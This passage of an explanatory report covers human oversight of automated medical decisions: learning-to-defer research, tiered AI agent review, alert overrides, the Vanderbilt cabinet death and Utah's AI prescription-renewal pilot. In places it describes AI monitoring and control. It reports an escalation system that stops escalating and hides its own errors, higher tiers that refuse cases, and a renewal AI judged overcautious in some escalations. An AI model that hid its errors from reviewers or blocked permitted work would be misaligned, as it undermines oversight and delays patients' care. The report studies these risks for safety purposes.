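Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a system. If all errors are equally serious and reviews use no resources, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They show that training the model first, estimating the expert's reliability separately and comparing the two can fail when the model is too simple to handle every case. A model trained this way has to fit all the patients and may fit none of them well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the cases the expert already handles well can be deferred, and the model can fit the rest better. Their method adds "defer" to the answers the model can give and trains it on records of past expert decisions.

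More elaborate methods do not always perform better than simple ones. In the river test by Yu and colleagues, Chow's plain confidence rule had a cost of 0.416 per day. A learned estimate of risk that combined six signals had a higher cost, 0.567, even though it was slightly better at ranking days by how likely the model was to be wrong. Two learning-to-defer methods had costs of 1.048 and 1.310, compared with 0.596 for a fully automatic policy with a cost-adjusted cut-off. Both were restricted versions that could not retrain the underlying model, so these results don't show how the full methods would have performed.

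In that test, the learned estimator had to recognise risks of around 1% from 1,195 examples, of which about 8% were errors. Clinics will face the same difficulty. Where errors are rare, a clinic needs hundreds of checked outcomes from low-risk renewals alone to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one.

### When reviewers run short of time

The formula treats each case separately and doesn't limit how many reach the clinician. She has time to review only 30 cases an hour, so she can't review them all if 40 of the 120 hourly requests exceed the threshold. Yu and colleagues show that she should take the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each extra review then saves no more than the one before.

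*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) reaches a similar result by putting a "shadow price" on each reviewer's time. In one of its examples, a hospital gives 90% of tasks to a model and 10% to a human expert. The expert should get the 10% on which her advantage over the model is greatest, which may not be the tasks that are hardest for the model. In the renewal formula, the shadow price is added to r. If a shadow price of 20 is needed to cut the queue to 30 cases, the weaker reviewer's threshold for lisinopril rises from 2.5% to 5.8%.

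Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make the threshold for escalation depend on the backlog. Their system escalates a case only when the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of reviewing it and delaying later cases, so a longer queue generally makes escalation less likely. In a test on medical exam questions, this rule worked better than one that ignored the queue whenever the experts could not keep up.

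In the model, experts are always right, and the system has to release its own answer when the queue is full. In a clinic, a prescription renewal that would be reviewed at 9:00 could go out unread at 11:00 because the queue had filled. That may be tolerable for moisturising cream, but for warfarin the clinic should hold the order or call in a second clinician, and it should set a maximum escalation threshold that no backlog can raise.

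*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) considers clinicians who are available only during their shifts and whose accuracy may fall as they tire. A tired clinician has a lower q in the formula, so she should be sent fewer cases just when a backlog is most likely. A fixed threshold cannot account for this, but a clinic could simply schedule shorter review sessions.

### Calibration and confident errors

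All these rules depend on a good estimate of p. A system is calibrated if the outputs to which it assigns a 2% risk are wrong about 2% of the time. If a system understates every risk by two percentage points, a clinic that sets its threshold at 2.5% escalates only cases whose true risk is above 4.5%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

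In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Much of the error cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated its accuracy at 80% on average when it was really 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

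The models also differed in when they escalated after being given a prediction's likely accuracy. Some tended to act once accuracy passed about 54%, while others still tended to escalate at 91%. Neither model size nor family predicted these differences. Updating the model could therefore change a clinic's escalation rate even if its rules stayed the same.

Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model to write out the expected-cost calculation, and it made almost no mistakes when given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Knowing p is therefore harder than doing the arithmetic. Newer models will score differently, which is a reason to test each one before relying on its judgement.

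Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. Suppose the clinic sends 90 renewals an hour without review, each with a true 1% risk of being wrong. About seven wrong orders will go out in an eight-hour day, even though their risk scores were accurate and below the threshold.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted confident errors among AI models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, assigned at least 90% probability to 1,200 of its judgements. Only 6% of these were wrong, but they made up 53% of its errors, and people reviewing only judgements below 90% would have missed them. For JEV, the judge model that the paper studies, 21% of errors were at or above 90%. A low share can also mean that a model is rarely confident, in which case the threshold saves people little work.

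Many confident errors arise because the system's input lacks the information that would lower its confidence. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to run the model several times and measure how far its answers agree. This does not catch the error when another patient's potassium result is in the record, because every run uses the same wrong number. The clinic needs checks that do not rely on the system's confidence, such as matching the name and date of birth on each result against the patient's record.

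Unfamiliar cases need a similar check. Yu and colleagues measured how far each case lay from the model's training data and treated cases beyond a set distance as having a risk of at least 50%. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, this check flagged every case. Reviewing everything gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but that result assumes perfect reviewers with unlimited time. A hospital that installs renewal software from elsewhere may also have to start by reviewing every case, and should plan its staffing accordingly.

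Escalation can also hide a system's mistakes. The renewal system gets feedback only on the cases a person reviews. If it overestimates its accuracy on one type of renewal, it stops escalating that type and no longer gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, identified the same problem on social media platforms, where moderators see only the posts that an algorithm selects. To address it, Saketos and colleagues have their system use a conservative estimate of its accuracy until it has enough reviews. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend the simpler safeguard of having people regularly review a representative sample of all outputs, whatever their scores.

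### Stronger models between the system and the person

A hospital can have other AI models review doubtful cases before sending any to a clinician. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system with three tiers of AI agents, which play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates a case's risk from low to critical, gives its confidence and reasoning, and votes on whether to escalate. If any agent votes to escalate, the system proposes moving the case to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with comments. The system can also request human review.

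With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the tiered system scored higher than the alternatives on healthcare safety benchmarks, for example 62.0% against 57.1% for the next best on medical triage. Removing the first tier lowered performance the most, but that tier also had the most agents, so part of the effect may come from the number removed. A clearer result is that putting the strongest models in the first tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier, while putting the weakest there lowered safety. A case that the first tier wrongly clears never reaches the later tiers.

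Kim and colleagues also found that requests for human review often came with higher agent confidence, which they call counterintuitive. Most of the ratings above 90% confidence were for cases that the agents considered high or critical risk. The finding is less surprising given that the agents were reporting confidence in their risk rating. An agent can be very sure that a case is dangerous, and the instructions told agents to escalate high-risk cases as well as those they were unsure about. Many of these requests came from the severity trigger, and a rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have missed them.

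The evidence that human review then helped is limited. Six doctors assessed 20 triage scenarios, and their feedback raised the system's correct answers from 8 to 12 without making any correct answer wrong. On their own, the doctors scored 51.8% on average. They agreed moderately on whether each case had needed a person, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the safety risks. The benchmark scores answers by how well they match a chosen ethical principle, such as fairness, so it does not show that patients would have been safer.

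Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue for using tiers to limit reviewers' workload. In their design, cheap models sort the cases, mid-range models screen them, and the strongest models judge the doubtful ones. People see only the cases that remain high-risk or unresolved. They say that if a mid-range model sent doubtful cases directly to people, its false alarms would soon overload the reviewers. They have not tested the design in a trial, but simple arithmetic shows its appeal.

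Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewals are wrong, and a small classifier flags 200 renewals, including 18 of the wrong ones. The clinician needs 400 minutes to read the 200, and only one in 11 contains an error. If a stronger model first reads the 200 and passes on 50, including 17 of the wrong ones, she needs 100 minutes and finds an error in about one in three, but one more wrong renewal goes out. The stronger model can't catch the two wrong renewals that the classifier cleared, which is why Kim and colleagues found that the first tier matters so much.

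Adding tiers creates a new way to miss errors, because a higher tier can refuse a case escalated to it. In the system that Kim and colleagues built, the second tier accepted 85.0% of the cases escalated to it, and the third tier accepted 70.1%. Refused cases don't get the extra review, so a hospital should log refusals and have people check some of them. If all the tiers use the same underlying model, they may also make the same mistakes, and agreement among three agents would then be little more evidence than the judgment of one.

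An agent can also hand over a task partway through. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a junior agent that keeps estimating its chance of success and transfers control to a stronger model when that chance falls too low.

Some cases should skip the stronger models and go straight to a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which concerns the labelling of online shopping data, sends ambiguous cases to people first, then routes the rest to either a cheap model or a slower one that reasons at length. In the renewal clinic, a patient's request for a person should go directly to the clinician, as should any medicine for which policy requires her judgement. If the clinic has never decided whether patients who missed their last blood test may have another month of tablets, those cases should also go to her, because a stronger model's answer would only be a guess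 and the clinic needs someone with the authority to decide.

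## Overriding a safety block: alerts, hard stops and emergency access

Approval gates and escalation rules let people restrain a system, but prescribing software also restrains people. For example, it may hold a clinician's lisinopril renewal because the patient takes spironolactone. Hospitals have used such blocks long enough to learn what happens when they are too easy or too hard to override.

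### What each kind of block demands

| Safeguard | What the software does with the order | What the clinician must do to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Shows a line about potassium beside it | Nothing, and she may never read the line |
| Interruptive alert | Opens a warning on top of it | Close the window |
| Soft stop | Holds it until she responds | Acknowledge the warning, often with a reason, and carry on |
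| Hard stop | Does not send it from her screen | Change the order or get a separate authorisation |
| Second-person authorisation | Holds it for a named colleague | Convince that colleague, who releases it under his own login |

The first three leave the decision with her. If she already knows why the patient takes both drugs, a soft stop delays her by a few seconds, while a hard stop may mean she has to make a phone call and the patient has to wait.

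Sources define "hard stop" differently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses the term much as the table does, for a block that a user can pass only by taking a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that requires a response before the prescriber can continue. Under that definition, a prescriber could pass a hard stop by ticking "yes" to a question about complying with the law. The North Carolina study also describes steering prescribers without stopping them by pre-filling the quantity, typically with three, five or seven days of opioids.

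### Why a 90% override rate is hard to interpret

Prescribers override most alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. Across 34 studies of drug-interaction alerts, override rates ranged from 55% to 98%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, calls rates above 90% a robust finding for interaction alerts, although these ranges suggest that such rates are common but not universal.

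The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many unhelpful ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so clinicians also miss warnings that could prevent harm. The 2026 review treats fatigue as a fault of the whole system, driven by the number of alerts, how specific they are and how well they fit the work.

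Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, using the records of 382 cases. Doctors had overridden the alert in 200 cases and not in the other 182. The researchers judged only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the overridden alerts, the other 172 overrides (86%) dismissed irrelevant ones. By the same arithmetic, at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were also irrelevant, so heeding an alert does not prove good judgement. The researchers chose these alerts because they expected them to be poor, so the 7.3% does not apply to alerts in general.

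An override rate cannot separate bad alerts from careless users. Suppose three hospitals each log 1,000 alerts and 900 overrides.

| Hospital | Alerts about a real danger | Real dangers overridden | Share of all overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor alerts, careful staff | 50 | 2 | 99.8% |
| B: good alerts, careless staff | 600 | 540 | 40% |
| C: poor alerts, careless staff | 50 | 45 | 95% |

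Hospital C shows why reviewing only overrides can mislead. Its reviewers would find that 95% of overrides were appropriate, yet staff dismissed nine in ten of the warnings that mattered. With so many irrelevant alerts, a clinician who dismisses nearly all of them unread will usually be right. The share of real dangers that staff acted on distinguishes A from C, and a hospital can estimate it only by reviewing a sample of both heeded and overridden alerts.

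Such reviews can be reliable. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher and a physician assessed 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They sampled more heavily from prescribers who often overrode alerts, which helps show whether those prescribers see different patients or are less likely to read the alerts.

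Comparing override rates between groups of patients can be just as informative. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appear only when a genetic test shows that a patient clears certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, far below the usual rate for interaction alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% (37 of 949, inferred from the published counts) when the patient had not. Clinicians who clicked without reading would not have produced that difference. They probably reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug. That may or may not be safe, but the software could at least show that history in the alert.

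Other alerts appear at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears before the pharmacist has finished listing a patient's home medicines and tells doctors to verify them. A doctor who overrides it is following the hospital's procedure. An audit should lead to the alert's repair or removal, because more training for doctors won't fix it.

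### A trial of a nearly hard stop

If people dismiss weak warnings, a hospital might try a stronger block. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and published in 2010. The trial's alert concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the hospitals, Strom considered this interaction one of the very few that research had shown to matter, so the alert was not a typical false alarm.

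The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, to two groups. In one group, a clinician who ordered either drug for a patient already on the other saw a message that the software could not process the order. The clinician could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular form of pneumonia, a reason clinicians used only seven times. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the way past it was deliberately inconvenient. The other group kept the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk.

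The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the first group, clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the second group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it, and the response was desirable in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

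The ten-minute measure probably favours the alert, because a pharmacist's call might still change the prescription later. It also measures prescribing rather than bleeding. Even so, a fourfold difference is large, and the block clearly changed what clinicians ordered.

The trial was due to last seven months, but the university's ethics board stopped it after about six because the block had delayed treatment for four patients:

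- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic needed to prevent infection.
- One patient waited a day for warfarin.
- Another patient waited three days for warfarin.

The researchers found no record of an infection or clot that the delays could have caused in these patients. But the alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so there was about one treatment problem for every 13 patients. The same board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert, because its members were so sure the alert would work.

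The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, with instructions to contact the pharmacy. Clinicians ordering warfarin were instructed only to discontinue the antibiotic. There was no written exception for patients who urgently needed warfarin and could not stop the antibiotic, although a clinician could still have phoned the pharmacy. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

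Strom and Schinnar say they cannot tell whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who went on to receive both drugs. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reason.

Later research supports interruption more than it supports hard stops. The 2025 review of prescribing alerts found evidence from randomised trials only for interruptive alerts. Every study of passive alerts in the review reported a benefit, but none was randomised, so there is no firm evidence that passive alerts work less well. It is also unclear whether better prescribing leads to healthier patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which searched for studies up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking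 software on patient outcomes as unproven.

### Emergency access to a locked cabinet

Some blocks control access to the medicine itself. Most US hospitals distribute drugs mainly through automated dispensing cabinets, which are locked and computer-controlled. Normally, a medicine appears under the patient's name on the cabinet's screen only after a pharmacist has reviewed the doctor's order. An override function lets a nurse take a medicine before that review, because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait for a pharmacist.

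The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, says in its *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024) that an override should begin with a medical order and end with a decision not to wait for the pharmacist. In practice, staff also override to take medicines that nobody has ordered. ISMP says people come to treat overriding as routine because it is so easy and seldom feels dangerous. Pharmacists and nurse managers are supposed to review overrides afterwards, but too often they do so inadequately or not at all.

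### The death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a 75-year-old woman died at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville after a nurse gave her the wrong drug from an automated dispensing cabinet. Federal inspectors investigated almost a year later. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) lists their findings and the hospital's response.

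The woman had come in with bleeding in the brain and was improving. On 26 December she went for a scan and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order reached the cabinet's system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. Radiology had a full schedule, and staff planned to send her back if nobody could come to sedate her. At 2:59 a nurse took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed to breathe.

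The nurse told inspectors that Versed had not appeared under the patient's name. The nurse then switched to the override function, typed "VE" and chose the first medicine listed. The cabinet searched by generic name unless the user selected brand names, so "VE" brought up vecuronium instead of Versed. The same setting may explain why the first search failed, since Versed was available under the patient's name from 2:49, according to the hospital's timeline.

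Besides saving time, the override opened a list of medicines beyond the patient's own orders, which let the nurse take one that no doctor had prescribed for the patient. The override exists to bypass pharmacist approval in emergencies, but a pharmacist had already approved the right drug. If the override had released only medicines with a matching order, the nurse could not have taken vecuronium.

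Several warnings remained. The screen showed that the drug was not in the patient's profile and, in a red box, that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium, unlike Versed, is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid. The nurse, who was talking to a trainee during the search, read the mixing instructions but did not recheck the name. None of these warnings required more than a click or a glance, so a distracted person could get past all of them.

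The checks that might have stopped the error were missing. The cabinet did not prompt the nurse to enter why a paralysing drug was needed or whether the patient was on a ventilator. Radiology did not yet have barcode scanning, which compares a medicine with the patient's orders at the bedside. Hospital policy listed vecuronium as a high-risk drug but gave no instructions for monitoring a patient after a dose. The nurse left after the injection. Radiology staff could see the patient on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. An emergency call went out at 3:29, half an hour after the nurse had opened the cabinet, and the patient died early the next morning.

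Prosecutors later charged the nurse with reckless homicide, but ISMP argued for correcting the system instead. ISMP wrote in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* that the same error could happen anywhere, because the weaknesses behind it were common in other hospitals.

### What changed afterwards

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list on 1 March 2018. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because its working group judged that delaying access in an emergency would be more dangerous than continuing to allow it. Inspectors pressed the hospital on this choice, but it is defensible because doctors use such drugs to put a breathing tube into patients who may have only minutes to live, and a hard stop could kill them.

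Keeping the override made it more important to prevent staff from selecting the wrong drug. After the inspection, the hospital changed the override screen so that staff could find paralysing drugs only by typing "PARA", which nobody looking for a sedative would do. It also added a warning that the patient must be ventilated, shrink-wrapped the vials, required two nurses to check each drug independently before giving it, and began monthly reports on overrides. Of these changes, the new search term addresses the nurse's slip most directly.

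ISMP recommends a more general version, in which staff must type at least five letters when they search on override. "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. But ISMP's *Call to Action* (2024) notes that some pairs of names share seven or more opening letters, as hydroxychloroquine and hydroxyzine do, and that a nurse who misspells an antidote in an emergency may not find it. ISMP would prefer software that keeps narrowing the list until only one name is left. In the meantime, it wants users to select a reason before they remove a high-risk drug. For paralysing drugs, its best practices say one way to do this is a screen where users give the purpose and confirm that the patient is or will be ventilated, with no option marked "other".

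The best practices also include a short override list, an order before every removal, and barcode scanning in short-stay areas such as radiology. Scanning is also a safety block, and staff find ways around it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*, ISMP tells hospitals in its 2026–2027 edition to test their barcodes and remove "proxy" scanning, in which staff scan a substitute code.

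### Who may pass a block, and what they should record

A block needs no override if no patient could ever benefit from passing it. Vincristine, a cancer drug given into a vein, is usually fatal or devastating if injected into the spinal fluid. ISMP therefore tells hospitals to supply it in a small bag that holds too much liquid for a spinal injection, and it knows of no accidental spinal injection from such a bag. Few prescribing decisions are this clear. Daily methotrexate tablets can kill a patient with arthritis, who should take them weekly, but some cancer patients need them every day. ISMP therefore recommends a hard stop on daily orders that requires the prescriber to verify a suitable cancer diagnosis.

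Where exceptions are legitimate, the choice of block should depend on how often they occur and how much harm a delay can do. A soft stop suits the lisinopril and spironolactone combination because the clinician can confirm the reason for it and check recent blood tests herself. A more dangerous pair, such as warfarin with the antibiotic in the Philadelphia trial, justifies requiring a second person's approval, provided that the hospital can reach one at any hour. As with an approval gate, an unanswered request should go to a named deputy. The alert should also show how to obtain either drug urgently.

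Second-person checks take staff time, and ISMP advises hospitals to limit independent double checks to the drugs with the greatest risk. In an emergency, the person at the bedside should be able to override the block alone. That permission should cover one ordered medicine for one patient and then expire. The renewal system should never be able to override a block on an order it wrote itself, because it could then supply the reason and continue without anyone considering the warning.

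The log should contain the same entries as an approval gate's log, plus the warning as it appeared on screen. For emergency access, it should also record what the patient received. At Vanderbilt, the patient's record had no entry for the vecuronium, and investigators could not determine the dose from the leftover syringes. Someone other than the person who overrode the block should review these entries soon afterwards, starting with drug removals that have no matching order.

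A target override rate is a poor substitute for reviewing individual cases. Said, Joosub and colleagues note in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that no national standard exists for an acceptable rate of cabinet overrides. A trauma unit will need more overrides than a ward for planned surgery, and pressure to reduce them could make a nurse hesitate when a patient cannot breathe.

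## Review after the action, and the gradual removal of approval

A dispensing-cabinet override lets a nurse take a medicine before the pharmacist checks it, because an emergency can't wait. Organisations also postpone checks on routine work, usually to save time, by letting the system act by itself, as at level A3, and having people review its work afterwards.

Review after the system has acted can take three forms. In retrospective review, a person examines every case. In sampled review, a person examines a share of the cases. In continuous monitoring, software or staff follow signals from all the cases, such as complaints or a sudden rise in approvals, and open an individual case only when a signal looks wrong.

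A later check can prevent only harm that hasn't happened yet. If a lisinopril renewal is a mistake, a review the same evening may come before the patient collects the tablets, while a review a week later can only stop her taking the rest. When her order falls outside the review sample, the review helps her only if the clinician finds the same fault in someone else's order and traces everyone it affected. Continuous monitoring covers every patient but detects only faults that produce a signal, and high potassium may produce none until it disturbs the heart's rhythm.

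### The Utah agreement

Utah has a written plan for moving prescription renewals from approval to later review. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some medicines for $4 through an AI service run by the company Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for these renewals, and either the Office or the company can end the arrangement at any time.

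The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. Lisinopril and spironolactone are on the list, but warfarin is not. The system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and checks the Surescripts network for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests her medicine requires. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal.

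The system must escalate the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the patient may be suffering complications from the medicine. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The agreement also mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but gives no values, so an outsider can't check them. If the software can't read the label or match the name, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of escalating the case, so no clinician learns that she may be about to run out of tablets.

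Physicians' involvement then decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What the review can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the order reaches the pharmacy | The wrong order |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the order has gone out | Harm from tablets the patient has not yet taken |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Mainly the same error in later patients |

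Phase one is an approval gate (A2), while the other two phases are A3. The largest change in safety therefore comes between phases one and two, even though physicians still review every case in phase two. The agreement sets no deadline for those reviews. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says review must come "soon after" the prescription, which could mean that evening or the following week. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires review of all of them.

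Accounts also differ on what the number 250 refers to. Nonalgorithmic describes physicians reviewing the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. The signed agreement requires review of every decision made for the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same count. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state could have adopted the stricter count later.

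Counting by drug class would require 2,250 reviewed requests before all nine classes left phase one, whereas counting by patient could end the phase with some drugs almost untested. If each of the 250 patients renewed one medicine, the average would be 1.3 patients per drug.

### The first nine months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overcautious.

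These figures mean that in about 6% of all cases the system would have sent a renewal that a physician wanted to hold, and in about 9% it escalated a case that a physician thought didn't need it. The first kind of disagreement is more serious, because an order that goes out without a needed blood test can injure someone, while an unnecessary escalation mostly delays a renewal.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement, which is a more generous measure. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Because the second physician saw only cases the first hadn't approved, the extra review could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved cases, they would probably have questioned some. The physicians also worked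 for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a high rate of agreement can't show whether that information was complete.

State officials made a fairer comparison in slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reporting that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. This suggests that many of the disagreements were over cases on which doctors themselves differ. An early status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the disagreements reported up to then as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. It also said that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

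On 22 October 2026 the Utah public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or under 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two percentages probably have different denominators, because patients can drop out, fail the identity check or ask for a drug that isn't on the list before the system makes any recommendation. The lower figure is more relevant to patients because it is closer to their chance of getting a renewal through the AI.

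Physicians flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns, with both reviewers disagreeing with the AI. If they reviewed about 600, that is roughly 2%, which is consistent with the 3% outside Doctronic's 97% figure. Doctronic says the pilot has caused no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one, the latest phase on public record. Officials have said the system must demonstrate consistent safety before the phase ends, so reaching 250 patients does not end it automatically. The agreement's original 12 months ended in late October 2026, and it allowed one extension of up to 12 months. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients, which would require an extension.

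### The medical board's objections and the state's replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the state had not consulted them before the launch, and that a renewal is a clinical decision. A doctor who renews a medicine is supposed to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Without that review, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

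The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office replied the next day. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the system asks about the same things a doctor would. They refused to suspend the pilot, saying it already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They also invited the board to review the data with them, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group. The oversight still appears to include little medical expertise. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the programme was a doctor.

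The state's main argument against suspension applies only to phase one, in which a physician approves each order and can ask for a missing blood result before the patient gets any tablets. Physicians asked for more information in 9% of the recommended renewals. In phase two, they would make such requests after the order had gone out. The board's objections are therefore much stronger against phase two than against the current phase.

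They also apply more strongly to a system that can't see the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but not why a doctor prescribed it or what has happened since. If a hospital has told the clinic to stop lisinopril, the old prescription can still look active. Nonalgorithmic quotes a line on this problem from Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

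The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed this problem in a May memo. The office conceded that a full record would allow better decisions, especially in long-term illness, where the right dose depends on how kidney function or blood pressure has changed. But it argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. The office acknowledged that this comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her in person.

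The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing. It decided against this because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the requirement could exclude the people the pilot is most likely to help. It recommended that Doctronic offer both options by the second visit and record why any patient declines. The state later listed improved record requirements among its changes to the pilot.

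The Office's own memo weakens its argument that a record would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memo names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and proposes compulsory laboratory tests for four other listed drugs. The list excludes some dangerous medicines, but many of those still on it require information that a pharmacy record doesn't contain.

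Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also point to the harm that patients suffer when they don't take their medicines, which they put at about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A strict approval process can contribute to this harm. But the estimate covers every reason for missing medicines, including cost and side effects, and nobody yet knows how many missed doses easier renewal prevents. About three months into the pilot, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

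### What a run of clean cases proves

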